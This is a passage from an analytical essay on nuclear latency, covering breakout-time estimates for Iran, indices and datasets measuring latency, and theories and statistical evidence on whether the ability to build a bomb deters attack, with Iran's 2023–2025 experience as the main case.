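The most obvious alternative yardstick is preparation for a nuclear test, but Levite and Dalton show that it can mislead badly. When the Soviet Union and the United States discovered in 1977 that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, South Africa had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start making weapons until the 1980s or early 1990s. Brazil prepared two test shafts and never used them. Fissile material is a better guide, but analysts favor it in large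 part because it is convenient, and Levite and Dalton warn that relying on it can produce very misleading assessments.

### Ten weapons' worth of uranium

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent before the attacks of June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By the agency's measure, about 42 kg of such uranium is enough for one bomb if the state enriches it further to 90 percent (Euronews, 2025). Those 42 kg contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, which the agency calls one significant quantity.

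432.9 kg ÷ 42 kg ≈ 10.3

The IAEA's full estimate of the stock, 440.9 kg, is enough for 10.5 weapons by this measure. Dividing the 440.9 kg by 25 kg would wrongly give more than 17, because the 25 kg refers to uranium-235 alone. The 10.5 is approximate. Some uranium-235 always stays behind during further enrichment, which lowers the number, but an experienced designer might need less than the IAEA assumes, which raises it.

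The result estimates how many weapons Iran's uranium could supply, not how soon Iran could build one. It was about ten on 12 June 2025, when Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at three plants, and still about ten two weeks later, after bombing had destroyed or badly damaged those plants. Before it could use the uranium, Iran would have to recover it, enrich it in a working plant, convert it to metal and build a device around it, and the division accounts for none of these steps. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs but added that this did not mean Iran had one, according to Gulf News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*. By the same method, Japan has material for about 1,240 weapons, but this does not mean it is a hundred times closer to a bomb than Iran.

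Production rates are just as easy to misread. In the spring of 2025 Iran was producing roughly one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium a month, according to the BBC's *Iran significantly growing uranium stockpile, warns UN nuclear agency*. That figure describes how fast its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent was growing. Iran was not making bombs.

### From a year to less than a week

Before the 2015 deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two or three months, and under the deal's limits they put it at about a year. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's top policy official, told Congress it was about twelve days. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said it was one or two weeks. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency said it was probably less than one week.

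That is a roughly fiftyfold fall, but only in the time needed for the material. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need several more months to produce an actual weapon. Suppose weaponisation takes six months. If Iran began it only after it had the uranium, the total time to a bomb would have fallen from about eighteen months to a little over six. If Iran did both at once, the total would have fallen from a year to six months. Either way, the time would have fallen by a factor of two or three, which is serious but much less than the fiftyfold fall for the material alone.

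A breakout time of a week also cannot fall much further, so the measure can show little additional progress towards a weapon. By 2024 the danger depended mostly on how much weaponisation work Iran had done. The American agencies' change of wording that July therefore mattered, although it did not concern uranium.

The time to a first bomb also doesn't show how many more could follow. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024), an unofficial study by the independent Institute for Science and International Security, estimates that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for almost ten weapons in one month, 13 in two and 16 in five. Most of the output would come in the first month, presumably because Iran would use its most enriched material first. A government that wanted a small arsenal would care more about how many weapons it could make than about how soon it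 could make the first.

Nobody outside Iran can now estimate with any confidence how far the country is from a weapon, because inspectors have lost track of both its uranium and its centrifuges. The IAEA does not expect to ever fill the gap in its record of centrifuge production.

### Sneak-out

Breakout time assumes that the state uses plants the inspectors know about. If it uses hidden sites instead, in a sneak-out, outsiders have no data for the calculation. Levite and Dalton expect the secret route to take longer, but think the difference would be extremely difficult to estimate rigorously. The longer route may still give outsiders less warning. They could learn of a breakout within days, though with little time to react, while a sneak-out might go unnoticed for years in which they could have acted.

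Eisenstadt lists Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran as states that tried to sneak out and were caught before they succeeded. This record is encouraging, although any list of known attempts will consist mostly of failures. He names North Korea as the only NPT member to have broken out openly. He also describes a slower approach, creep-out, in which a state gradually builds up its stock of nuclear material at plants under IAEA safeguards so that it can later break out or move the material to a secret site. Iran's accumulation of uranium enriched to 60 percent fits that description.

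A stock of 60 percent enriched uranium makes a hidden enrichment site more dangerous. A small secret plant would need a long time to produce a bomb's worth of uranium from natural uranium, but much less if it started at 60 percent. This makes the uninspected enrichment plant at Isfahan especially worrying. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex where Iran kept much of its 60 percent uranium.

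Analysts disagree about when a breakout begins. The usual definition focuses on building the bomb, but Eisenstadt thinks that stage is too late for an effective response. He would also count the diversion of highly enriched uranium to a site outside IAEA safeguards. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. If Iran then moved uranium without declaring it, it began a breakout by Eisenstadt's definition, even if it only wanted to protect the uranium from further attacks. Counting diversion gives earlier warning, but in wartime it would also produce more false alarms.

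### The claim about forty countries

Outsiders once had good data on Iran, but claims about the whole world have often rested on much less. Sagan (2010) showed this in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* by tracing one such claim to its origin. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told its general conference that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. He added that if they had the required fissile material, the world would be relying on their good intentions. Others dropped the condition about fissile material. Greenpeace claimed in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months, and that ElBaradei had admitted it. Austria changed "know-how" to "technical capability" in a 2007 statement.

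The same thing happened in 2006, when ElBaradei warned that another 20 or 30 states might acquire the capacity to make weapons in a very short time. He was describing a future in which many more countries had enrichment and reprocessing plants, but several writers quoted him as if those states already had that capacity.

Sagan found a similar mistake in academic work. In 1984 the political scientist Stephen Meyer published an index of ten technical and economic indicators, including steel, electricity and nitric acid production. He could not measure whether a country had competent nuclear engineers, so he assumed it did if it had run a research reactor for three years. He assumed it had specialists in explosives and electronics if it manufactured cars, or if it assembled them and also made radios and televisions. He counted 34 capable states in 1982. Richard Stoll later updated the list and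 counted 48 for 1992, partly because he assumed that any state could buy uranium on the world market. He classed North Korea as lacking the capability, although it had removed spent fuel containing plutonium from its reactor in each of the previous three years.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke improved the index in 2007 by dropping three indicators that were too common to be useful, but did not treat enriched uranium or plutonium as necessary for a weapon. On their index for 2001, Trinidad and Tobago ranked above North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. South Africa, which had built six nuclear weapons and still held 450 to 600 kg of highly enriched uranium in 2002, ranked below Egypt.

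Scholars used these numbers in arguments about policy. Jo and Gartzke concluded that enthusiasm for the NPT was misplaced because the spread of technology outweighed the treaty's effect. The political scientist Jacques Hymans used Stoll's data to argue that controls on the supply of nuclear technology were becoming less useful. Sagan replied that the indices measured how self-sufficient a country would be in a long programme, whereas latency is how quickly it could get a weapon from its current position. He is right that speed is the more useful measure for judging the treaty, since a country with factories and physicists but no enrichment or reprocessing plant is years from a bomb.

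### Counting plants instead of factories

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents the Nuclear Latency dataset, which covers 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012. The dataset records when each plant operated, which process it used, whether it was a laboratory, pilot or commercial plant, and whether it was secret or under IAEA safeguards. A country counts as latent in any year when it has at least one such plant running. Researchers who think a laboratory is too little can use a stricter test that counts only pilot and commercial plants.

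By this method, 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs at some time in those 73 years. By Stoll's index, 48 countries had that capacity in a single year. Ten of the 31 went on to acquire arsenals and 21 did not, so a plant is not a reliable sign that a bomb will follow.

The dataset is a large improvement on counting car factories, but it covers only the fissile material part of the problem, not warhead design, delivery or the quality of the staff. It can include secret plants only after somebody has exposed them. A count of working plants is also a poor measure of stocks. South Africa, for example, closed its enrichment plants in the 1990s but kept the uranium. A yes-or-no coding puts a country with one small laboratory in the same group as one with an industrial plant, unless the researcher uses the details about size.

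Bradley Smith and William Spaniel tried to combine the two approaches. They infer nuclear proficiency, which nobody can observe directly, from many visible activities, including industrial and nuclear ones. Their statistical model estimates from the data how much each activity reveals about proficiency, so a rare and difficult activity counts for more than a common one, whereas a simple index gives one point for each. The model also gives a margin of uncertainty for every country's score in every year, which the older indices lacked. The scores are useful for comparing countries or following one over time. But they have no unit, so nobody can convert them into months from a weapon, and a state that hides its work will still appear less proficient than it is.

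### Timetables

Sagan reviews three studies that tried to estimate directly how many months a state would need to build a weapon. *Swords from Plowshares* (1977), by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, sorted countries by what they already had. Robert Harney and colleagues (2006) broke a first uranium bomb project into 196 tasks and added up the time. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, looked at how long past enrichment and reprocessing programmes had taken.

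| Study | Starting point | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Wohlstetter and colleagues | Full access to fissile material | One year to a first bomb |
| Wohlstetter and colleagues | A reactor, but no separated material | Four years to a first bomb |
| Wohlstetter and colleagues | No nuclear infrastructure | At least six years to a first bomb |
| Harney and colleagues | A prototype enrichment plant | About four years to a first bomb |
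| Harney and colleagues | Uranium concentrate and a crash programme | Five years to six bombs |
| Pacific Northwest | Start of a centrifuge programme | Fourteen years on average to significant quantities of enriched uranium |

Wohlstetter and Harney based their times on American experience, so they could be too short or too long for other countries. A poorer country might lack the organisation to work so fast. It might also skip much of the testing and safety work that American designers considered normal, or have done part of the job in secret beforehand. This helps explain how Harney's four years and Milley's several months could both apply to a country that already had an enrichment plant. The laboratory's averages avoid the American bias, but they mix rich and poor countries and different decades, and only 7 of the 18 countries interested in centrifuges got a successful production programme.

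The 1977 timetable was a poor guide to which countries would build a bomb. Of the nine states it put one year away, including Japan, Canada and Sweden, only South Africa built one. Pakistan was in the four-year group, and North Korea was in neither group. Wohlstetter's team also put Israel four years away, although leaked American intelligence had suggested seven years earlier that Israel had enough plutonium for a weapon and parts ready for quick assembly. The team had acknowledged that its times were rough approximations. Sagan concludes more broadly that any general measure of latency is likely to be "a chimera", because states with the same technology differ in urgency, competence and the kind of arsenal they want. The difference in arsenals helps explain why outsiders often estimate that Japan would need six months to a year, while the Japanese government's own study, which assumed a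 small missile warhead, estimated three to five years.

### Knowledge that people lose

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that a state can lose weapons capability it once had, a possibility that all these methods leave out. They interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that the work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and do not write down. A designer has to judge whether a calculation can be trusted, and a machinist has to know when a part is good enough. Experienced staff pass these skills on to new staff, and if nobody practises them for a generation, documents alone will not be enough to recover them.

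Two historical cases give them some support. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. This took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though the British knew a bomb was possible and several of their scientists had worked on the American one. Half a century later, the United States had trouble remaking a material code-named Fogbank for an existing warhead. Government auditors found in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that most of the staff who knew it had gone.

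A well-known experiment suggests a limit to the argument. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published information, and within three years they had a credible design. But they never had to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge concerns how to build a bomb. A state may also accept a cruder weapon than those made by the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied. Losing tacit knowledge therefore probably slows a state that starts again but does not stop it, and nobody can calculate the delay in advance.

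The strength of a state's hedge depends partly on whether its experienced weapons designers are still working, which breakout time does not measure. South Africa's enriched uranium will last indefinitely, but most of the people who built its bombs in the 1980s are at or past retirement age. Iran's archive of warhead work could not give a new team the experience of the people who did that work.

### Badly managed programmes

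Hymans argues that bad management also makes a bomb take longer to build. He found that successful weapons projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about seventeen if they began later, even though technology had spread. He attributes much of the delay to rulers who run the state through personal favour, interfere with their scientists and drive out good ones. Elena Ceaușescu, the president's wife, oversaw Romania's programme and hired scientists mainly according to whether they would support her candidacy for a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In Egypt in the 1960s, President Nasser kept the nuclear budget small partly because the head of the programme was an ally of his chief rival.

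Sagan calls the approach promising but points to two difficult cases. North Korea built the bomb despite sanctions and a highly personal dictatorship. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was corrupt and frightened its officials into exaggerating, yet after the 1991 war its secret programme turned out to be much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated. Stricter export controls may also explain part of the later delays. Hymans gives good reason to doubt the shortest estimates for such states, but not to assume that the states will fail.

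### How quickly a disarmed state could rearm

Disarmament by the nuclear powers would require the same measurements, with more at stake. Sagan asks whether disarmed states could rearm in five days, five weeks, five months or five years, because a world where they could do so in days would be very unstable. *Nuclear Weapons Production Complexes in a Disarmed World* (2023) treats the irreversibility of disarmament as a matter of degree. Its grid lists the facilities that make simple fission weapons along one side and possible restrictions on them along the other, so that negotiators could choose a combination for each country.

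A disarming state cannot close all its weapons plants at once, because some of them are also needed to take the weapons apart and store what is left. It therefore has to keep part of its ability to rearm until the dismantling is finished. In countries where one plant serves both the military and the power stations, restricting it would also affect the electricity supply. Secrecy is also a problem, because most public information is about the American weapons complex, and other countries' complexes differ from it.

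The article concentrates on factories and leaves out most research and testing sites, though it discusses how laboratories contribute to production. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, weapons designers matter at least as much as factories, and their skills would fade even if no one restricted their work. Disarmament would then become harder to reverse with each passing year, but a nervous government would also have a reason to keep its designers employed.

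### Insiders and outsiders

Every estimate also depends on who makes it. Levite and Dalton think that even honest experts with good information would disagree. Scientists inside a programme know exactly what works and what does not, but they have usually never assembled a complete weapon and may underestimate how hard that is. They may also be unaware of foreign sabotage. Some have reasons to mislead their superiors, as Iraqi scientists apparently did when they promised Saddam faster progress than was technically feasible.

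Foreign experts mostly come from countries that built their weapons decades ago, and they tend to assume that others will be as cautious about safety and reliability. They may also overrate the effect of sabotage that the scientists haven't noticed. In Iraq, the scientists promised more progress than they made, and the CIA failed to detect some of the progress they did make.

Political leaders then play the estimates up to justify action or down to avoid it. An estimate is easier to judge if it comes with its assumptions about the starting stock, the kind of weapon produced, and whether the state is working openly. Few public statements about breakout include all three. Even so, governments have to act on what they believe about an opponent's progress. Levite and Dalton suppose that Egyptian officials had their own assessment of Israel's nuclear capability before the October 1973 war, and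 that it may have differed considerably from the American, British, and Israeli assessments.

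## What an unbuilt weapon gains a state and what it risks

A government that thinks an opponent could soon build a bomb may become more cautious, or it may attack before the bomb exists. States with the means to build one have often tried to encourage caution. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it had to start making a bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". The threat had some technical basis, since Yugoslavia was running a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade by 1966.

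The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann begins *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his book *Influence without Arms* (2024), with Kukoč's warning. He thinks latent nuclear deterrence can work, but only under conditions that are hard to meet. Other scholars think it hardly works. Iran has since tried it during a war.

### Three kinds of threat

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by convincing it that the action would bring it too much harm or would likely fail. The opponent has to believe both that the threat is real and that it will be spared if it holds back. Fuhrmann describes three ways a state without a bomb can try to meet these requirements.

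The mildest form of deterrence without weapons is deterrence by proliferation, in which the state threatens only to build the weapon. If it does, its opponent has to live with another nuclear-armed state. In 1961 President Nasser said Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. States have also aimed such threats at their protectors, as the Japanese official Takuya Kubo recommended. In 1973 Spain gave the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study showing that it could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, interprets this as a request for more American protection.

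In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb during a war and then use it. This is a far worse punishment, but the state has to survive long enough to inflict it. Analysts don't think Japan has a bomb today, but China and North Korea have to consider that it might build one during a long war with them.

Deterrence by doubt depends on the opponent being unsure whether the state already has a weapon. Before the ground war against Iraq in February 1991, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops. Iraq had in fact begun a crash programme after invading Kuwait and hoped to have a bomb by April. The coalition attacked despite this doubt and won before April.

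### What the threat needs to work

Fuhrmann's theory has three conditions: the means to make fissile material, high stakes and restraint.

Enrichment or reprocessing plants matter because they shorten the time a state would need to build a bomb and punish an opponent. If the state were five years from a bomb, the opponent could meanwhile overthrow its government, bomb its laboratories or wear it down with sanctions. The opponent's leaders may also care less about a punishment that will fall on their successors. A working plant is also a more convincing signal than a speech because it is expensive and can provoke foreign pressure. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina, but only Argentina was enriching uranium, and it was Argentina that worried other governments.

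Building a bomb can bring sanctions and isolation and is hard to reverse, so a state's threat to build one is believable only when the stakes are high. Nobody expected Japan to build a bomb when Russian military aircraft briefly entered its airspace in January 2006, but the threat would be more believable if Japan were invaded.

Restraint gives an opponent reason to believe that the state will not build a bomb if left alone. An opponent that expects the state to build one regardless gains nothing by holding back and may attack while it still can. Fuhrmann allows that a restrained state may explore the nuclear option to some extent. He calls a programme unrestrained when political leaders have decided to build the bomb, the effort is a high priority with broad domestic support, and they have no intention of reversing course. Restraint is essential to deterrence by proliferation and lowers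 the risk of attack for any latent state. But it undermines deterrence by doubt, because a state that proves it has no bomb also shows its opponents that they can attack without immediate nuclear retaliation.

Meeting all three conditions makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it. An impulsive opponent may not think several steps ahead, and one that wants a lot may accept the consequences. Fuhrmann therefore expects the political benefits of latency to be small and inconsistent. Because this claim is modest, a single failure can't easily disprove the theory.

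### How close is too close

Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* argues that a state has the most leverage at a middle level of capability. A state far from a bomb cannot credibly threaten to build one. A state very close to a bomb can easily make that threat, but it struggles to convince anyone that it will stop if it gets what it wants. Both the threat and the promise are credible when a state is between these points, roughly where it can produce fissile material but has not gone much further towards a weapon.

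Fuhrmann accepts that reassurance matters but thinks being technically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence. In his view, an advanced state can still show restraint by accepting IAEA safeguards, avoiding explosives work that has no civil use, and not preparing a test site.

Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they focus on different subjects. Volpe mainly studies compellence, which means making an opponent do something or give something up. A government asked to make a concession wants to know what it will get in return, so a doubtful promise can ruin the deal, while a government deciding whether to attack may need less assurance. But *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* notes that Volpe thinks the same tension could also complicate deterrence. Japan's example supports Fuhrmann's view, since Japan has a large capability and few foreign governments believe it is planning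 a bomb. Iran's example before June 2025 supports Volpe's, because each technical advance made Iran's assurances harder to believe.

### The sceptics

Much of the early argument was about disarmament. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, so that any aggressor would still expect annihilation. Michael Mazarr later developed the idea under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals".

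The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought unbuilt arsenals would be "at best a shaky deterrent". In a crisis, each state would fear that its rival was about to rearm and would hurry to rearm first. A state with deployed weapons has no need to race, because it can already retaliate. Sir Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, doubted that leaders everywhere would have the foresight to be deterred by a weapon that an opponent might build later.

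These are strong objections to replacing existing arsenals with the ability to rebuild them. They are weaker against the claim that an unarmed state gains something from latency in today's world, because a poor substitute for a bomb may still be better than nothing. The political scientists Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark challenge that claim too, arguing that latency invites pressure and preventive attack, and that by itself it "provides few security benefits". Their argument is harder to dismiss because it rests on data about actual disputes.

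### What the statistics show

The first of Fuhrmann's several statistical studies of latency, written with Tkach, found preliminary evidence that latent states were targeted less often in militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war. It used the pair's dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 2017, Mehta and Whitlark used a different research design, looked only at violent disputes, and found no significant relationship between latency and being a target.

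In *Conventional Wisdom?*, Sobek, Foster and Robison compared the progress of nuclear weapons programmes with the onset of military conflict from 1945 to 2001. They found that the closer a state came to acquiring a nuclear weapon, the greater its risk of attack.

These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured different things. A civil enrichment plant in the Netherlands counts as latency in the plant dataset, but it is not a weapons programme. If opponents care about intent, a plant could discourage attack in one country and a weapons programme could provoke it in another.

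Fuhrmann (2024), in *Reaping Rewards*, examined how fatal military disputes, international crises, agreement on foreign policy and American troop deployments changed after states first acquired latency. According to his later summary, restrained states with enrichment or reprocessing had fewer crises, agreed more with their rivals on foreign policy and, if they were American allies, hosted more American troops. Their adversaries were also less likely to arm. Unrestrained states deterred less reliably and risked preventive attack and arms races.

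The sample is small for such fine distinctions. Lodgaard, of the Norwegian Institute for International Affairs, reports in a review of the book that thirteen countries reached only partial latency, producing fissile material in laboratory quantities. Ten more could make enough for at least one bomb but never built one. Several of those ten were under American protection, which could explain their peaceful relations even if latency had no effect. Governments also choose when to build these plants, and may do so when they already expect trouble or feel safe enough to risk foreign pressure. Fuhrmann tracks changes within each country, which reduces these problems but cannot remove them.

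Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, looked for benefits other than avoiding war. The United States made more cooperative overtures towards states that had laboratory-scale plants and did not hide them, and fewer towards states that tried to keep their plants secret. It may have been offering cooperation in exchange for restraint, or it may have been friendlier to the more open states for other reasons.

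Preventive attack is a real risk, whatever the averages show. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants.

### A simple model of the decision to attack

A short calculation shows why the same capability can deter an attack or invite one. Suppose an opponent would suffer a loss L if a state acquired a bomb. If it leaves the state alone, there is a chance q₀ that the state builds a bomb anyway. If it attacks, it pays a cost C, and there is a chance q₁ that the state then tries to build one in response. The share of the state's capability that survives the attack is r, which the model treats as the chance that such an attempt succeeds. The opponent attacks if the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the cost:

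q₀ × L − r × q₁ × L > C

The table uses illustrative numbers, not estimates for any real state. In every row, q₁ is 0.6.

| Chance of building anyway (q₀) | Share surviving (r) | Expected gain before costs | When the opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.10L | Never, even if attacking were free |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14L | When C is below 0.14L |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20L | When C is below 0.20L |
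| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44L | When C is below 0.44L |

In the top row, the opponent expects an attack to make a bomb more likely, because half the capability would survive and the state would then have a much stronger motive to use it. With q₀ at 0.2, attacking can benefit the opponent only if less than a third of the capability survives.

Restraint matters so much in the model because the threat to build a bomb deters only an opponent who expects the state to hold back in peace. If the opponent thinks the state is as likely to build a bomb in peace as after an attack, q₀ equals q₁ and the threat does not deter an attack. Any attack that destroys part of the programme then has some value, and only the losses the opponent expects from attacking can prevent it.

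A state that hides equipment, digs tunnels or does weapons research can easily make its position worse. These steps make the programme harder to destroy, which raises r, but they also make the opponent think a bomb is coming anyway, which raises q₀. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while q₀ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the opponent's expected gain from attacking increases from 0.14L to 0.20L.

The model leaves out time, although an attacker may be satisfied with delaying a bomb by three years, and it assumes a single attack when the attacker could return. It counts only the loss from the state having a bomb, so it does not cover deterrence by delayed attack or by doubt. It also leaves out allies, who might restrain the attacker or join in. It treats capability as shrinking smoothly, but a tenth of Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium would still be enough for one weapon by the IAEA's measure.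 Every probability in the model is the opponent's guess, which may be wrong.

### Iran's threats from October 2023 to January 2025

Iran is the best-documented recent test. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, by Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst and White House official, examines it, mainly between Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Brewer uses Iranian actions and public statements, press reports, unclassified American intelligence assessments, and his own conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. These sources are better evidence of what American officials feared than of what Iran's leaders thought, which he mostly has to infer.

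He thinks Iran wanted its nuclear capability to hold off censure by the IAEA's board, limit retaliation for attacks by the armed groups it supported, and stop Israel from striking important targets inside Iran.

Until about April 2024, Iran had reason to think this was working. The United States first responded to attacks on its forces in late October 2023, after 19 attacks in ten days. By early February 2024 there had been more than 170 attacks, and the United States retaliated most strongly only after one of them killed three American soldiers. Washington also persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA board meetings of November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would expand its nuclear programme in response. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran had achieved deterrence without breaking any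 rules. Salehi made his remarks about the gearbox and the engine a month later.

The threats became explicit in April. Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria on 1 April, and on 13 April Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's reply, the officer in charge of protecting its nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could lead Iran to reconsider its nuclear doctrine. In May, Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran would have "no choice but to change our military doctrine" if its existence were threatened. According to Brewer, Iranian officials had never before threatened to build nuclear weapons if an opponent crossed particular red lines. Some of the statements were probably coordinated, while others seem to have come from a real argument within the elite.

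In its reply on 19 April, Israel destroyed air-defence equipment guarding a nuclear site but did not strike the site itself. Iranian officials may have concluded that the threats had worked.

Over the following months, Iran lost much of what had protected its nuclear programme. The IAEA's board censured Iran in June. Iran had counted on Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group, to retaliate for any attack on Iranian territory. In September Israel killed the group's leaders and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October and did little damage. On 26 October Israel destroyed Iran's best air-defence systems and much of its capacity to make missile fuel.

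Iran then made fewer nuclear threats, even though it had more reason to fear an attack. Between its October missile attack and Israel's reply, the nearest thing to an official threat was a call by 39 of the 290 members of parliament for a new defence doctrine. Eslami stressed that leaving the NPT would take many steps and a long time. Brewer thinks Iran's leaders had realised that the threats invited an attack and could force them to either follow through or back down.

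Iran also appears to have moved closer to a weapon in secret. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence saw signs that Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgical research that could be useful for a bomb. American officials said this was not a renewed weapons programme. By early 2025 Iran was reportedly exploring ways to make a crude device quickly. The public did not know about the work, but Israel did, and it became a key reason for Israel's attack in June 2025.

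### How much of the failure was nuclear

Brewer concludes that Iran's nuclear capability helped it hold off diplomatic pressure and American retaliation for a while, but failed entirely to prevent Israeli strikes on strategic targets. Overall, he writes, "more nuclear capability correlated with less security".

The correlation is real, but Iran was also losing its other defences over the same months. Hezbollah's missiles and Iran's own had made an attack risky, regardless of whether Iran might later build a bomb. Once Israel had destroyed or discredited them, C in the model fell sharply. With the same uranium and an intact Hezbollah, Iran might have avoided the attack. Brewer gives this weakness a large role, describing a nuclear programme advanced enough to alarm Iran's enemies and vulnerable enough to tempt them to attack.

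Iran had also made its threats less credible. Its officials disagreed about whether the red line was an attack on Iranian soil, on nuclear facilities or on the state's survival. By early 2025 Israel had crossed most of the lower thresholds, and Iran had not built a bomb. Israel's intelligence was also good enough for it to expect to detect a dash for a weapon in time to bomb the programme. In the model's terms, both q₁ and r looked lower than Iran needed.

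Brewer may slightly underrate how much Iran's latency deterred an attack in October 2024, when Israel considered striking the nuclear sites but did not. He attributes Israel's restraint mainly to pressure from the Biden administration, and the attack under Trump supports him. But he acknowledges that the escalation the Biden administration feared might have included Iran leaving the NPT or building a weapon. If so, Iran's latency deterred Washington to some extent, and Washington restrained Israel. That protection lasted only until the United States had a president willing to take the risk.

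### Whether Iran refutes the theory

Brewer thinks Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions and therefore should have succeeded. It could produce fissile material, and the stakes were high. He is less certain about its restraint, because American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb but also saw Iran closing the remaining technical gaps. To a government that felt threatened, the difference between getting closer to a bomb and deciding to build one may no longer have mattered.

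Fuhrmann had judged the case differently in April 2025, two months before the strikes. He wrote that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was bent on building a weapon. In his view, this belief had already ruled out deterrence by proliferation and was leading to calls for a preventive attack. On this account, Iran failed the restraint condition because its opponents did not believe in its restraint, regardless of what Khamenei had decided.

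Fuhrmann's interpretation is more persuasive, because deterrence depends on what an opponent believes. But it exposes a weakness in the theory, which defines an unrestrained programme by what a state's own leaders have decided. By that definition, Iran was restrained. If scholars can switch to the opponent's perception when deterrence fails, they can explain away almost any failure. Fuhrmann cannot be accused of this in Iran's case, because he made the judgement before the event.

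Other parts of the theory matched events less well. Fuhrmann thought Iran could still rely on delayed attack or doubt if it convinced opponents that its capability would survive a first strike. He thought convincing them might be easier than it seemed. Most of Iran's enriched uranium did survive, but the prospect of its survival did not prevent the attack. His book also argued that working enrichment plants make unattractive targets, because they are usually part of a dispersed programme, scientists can rebuild them, and bombing nuclear sites can spread radioactive material. Israel and the United States bombed such plants anyway, and Israel also killed scientists.

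Iran's experience therefore weakens the claim that being closer to a bomb brings more influence, though it does not refute the main theory. It is much stronger evidence against a simpler belief, once common, that the capability alone deters attack. Mohamed ElBaradei said in 2004 that a really smart state would develop only the capability, "and that is the best deterrence". The following year Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president of Iran, said that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, attacking it would be "foolhardy".

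### Germany, the Netherlands and Japan

In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed. All three can make fissile material, and few if any foreign observers think they are rushing to build a bomb. In the model, q₀ is close to zero for them, so an opponent would gain almost nothing by attacking to prevent a bomb. In 2025 he rated South Korea lower because it has done only laboratory-scale enrichment and reprocessing, and thought Poland's prospects were bleak because it has done neither.

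These rankings are better evidence of low risk than of large gains. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have American protection, and no rival has come close to attacking them over their nuclear plants, so their safety is weak evidence on whether latency would deter a determined enemy. If they lost that protection, they would have a stronger motive to build a bomb, and their opponents would know it. Their leverage over Washington is also uncertain, because threatening to build a bomb works only on a government that objects to their having one. Trump has previously endorsed the idea of a nuclear-armed Japan, and if that became American policy, Japan could no longer use the prospect of a bomb to keep American protection.

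## Signs that separate hedging from peaceful activity

The common view that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are not preparing a bomb is a judgement about intent. Outsiders cannot observe intent, and a government that hedges is unlikely to admit it, so analysts have to infer intent from what a state builds, says and hides. Three frameworks are meant to make this inference more systematic. They sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same country, partly because their designers were asking different questions.

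### Technical work, national narrative and diplomacy

In *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014), Bowen and Moran define hedging as "nuclear latency with intent" and look for the intent in a state's technical development, in what its leaders tell their own public, and in its nuclear diplomacy.

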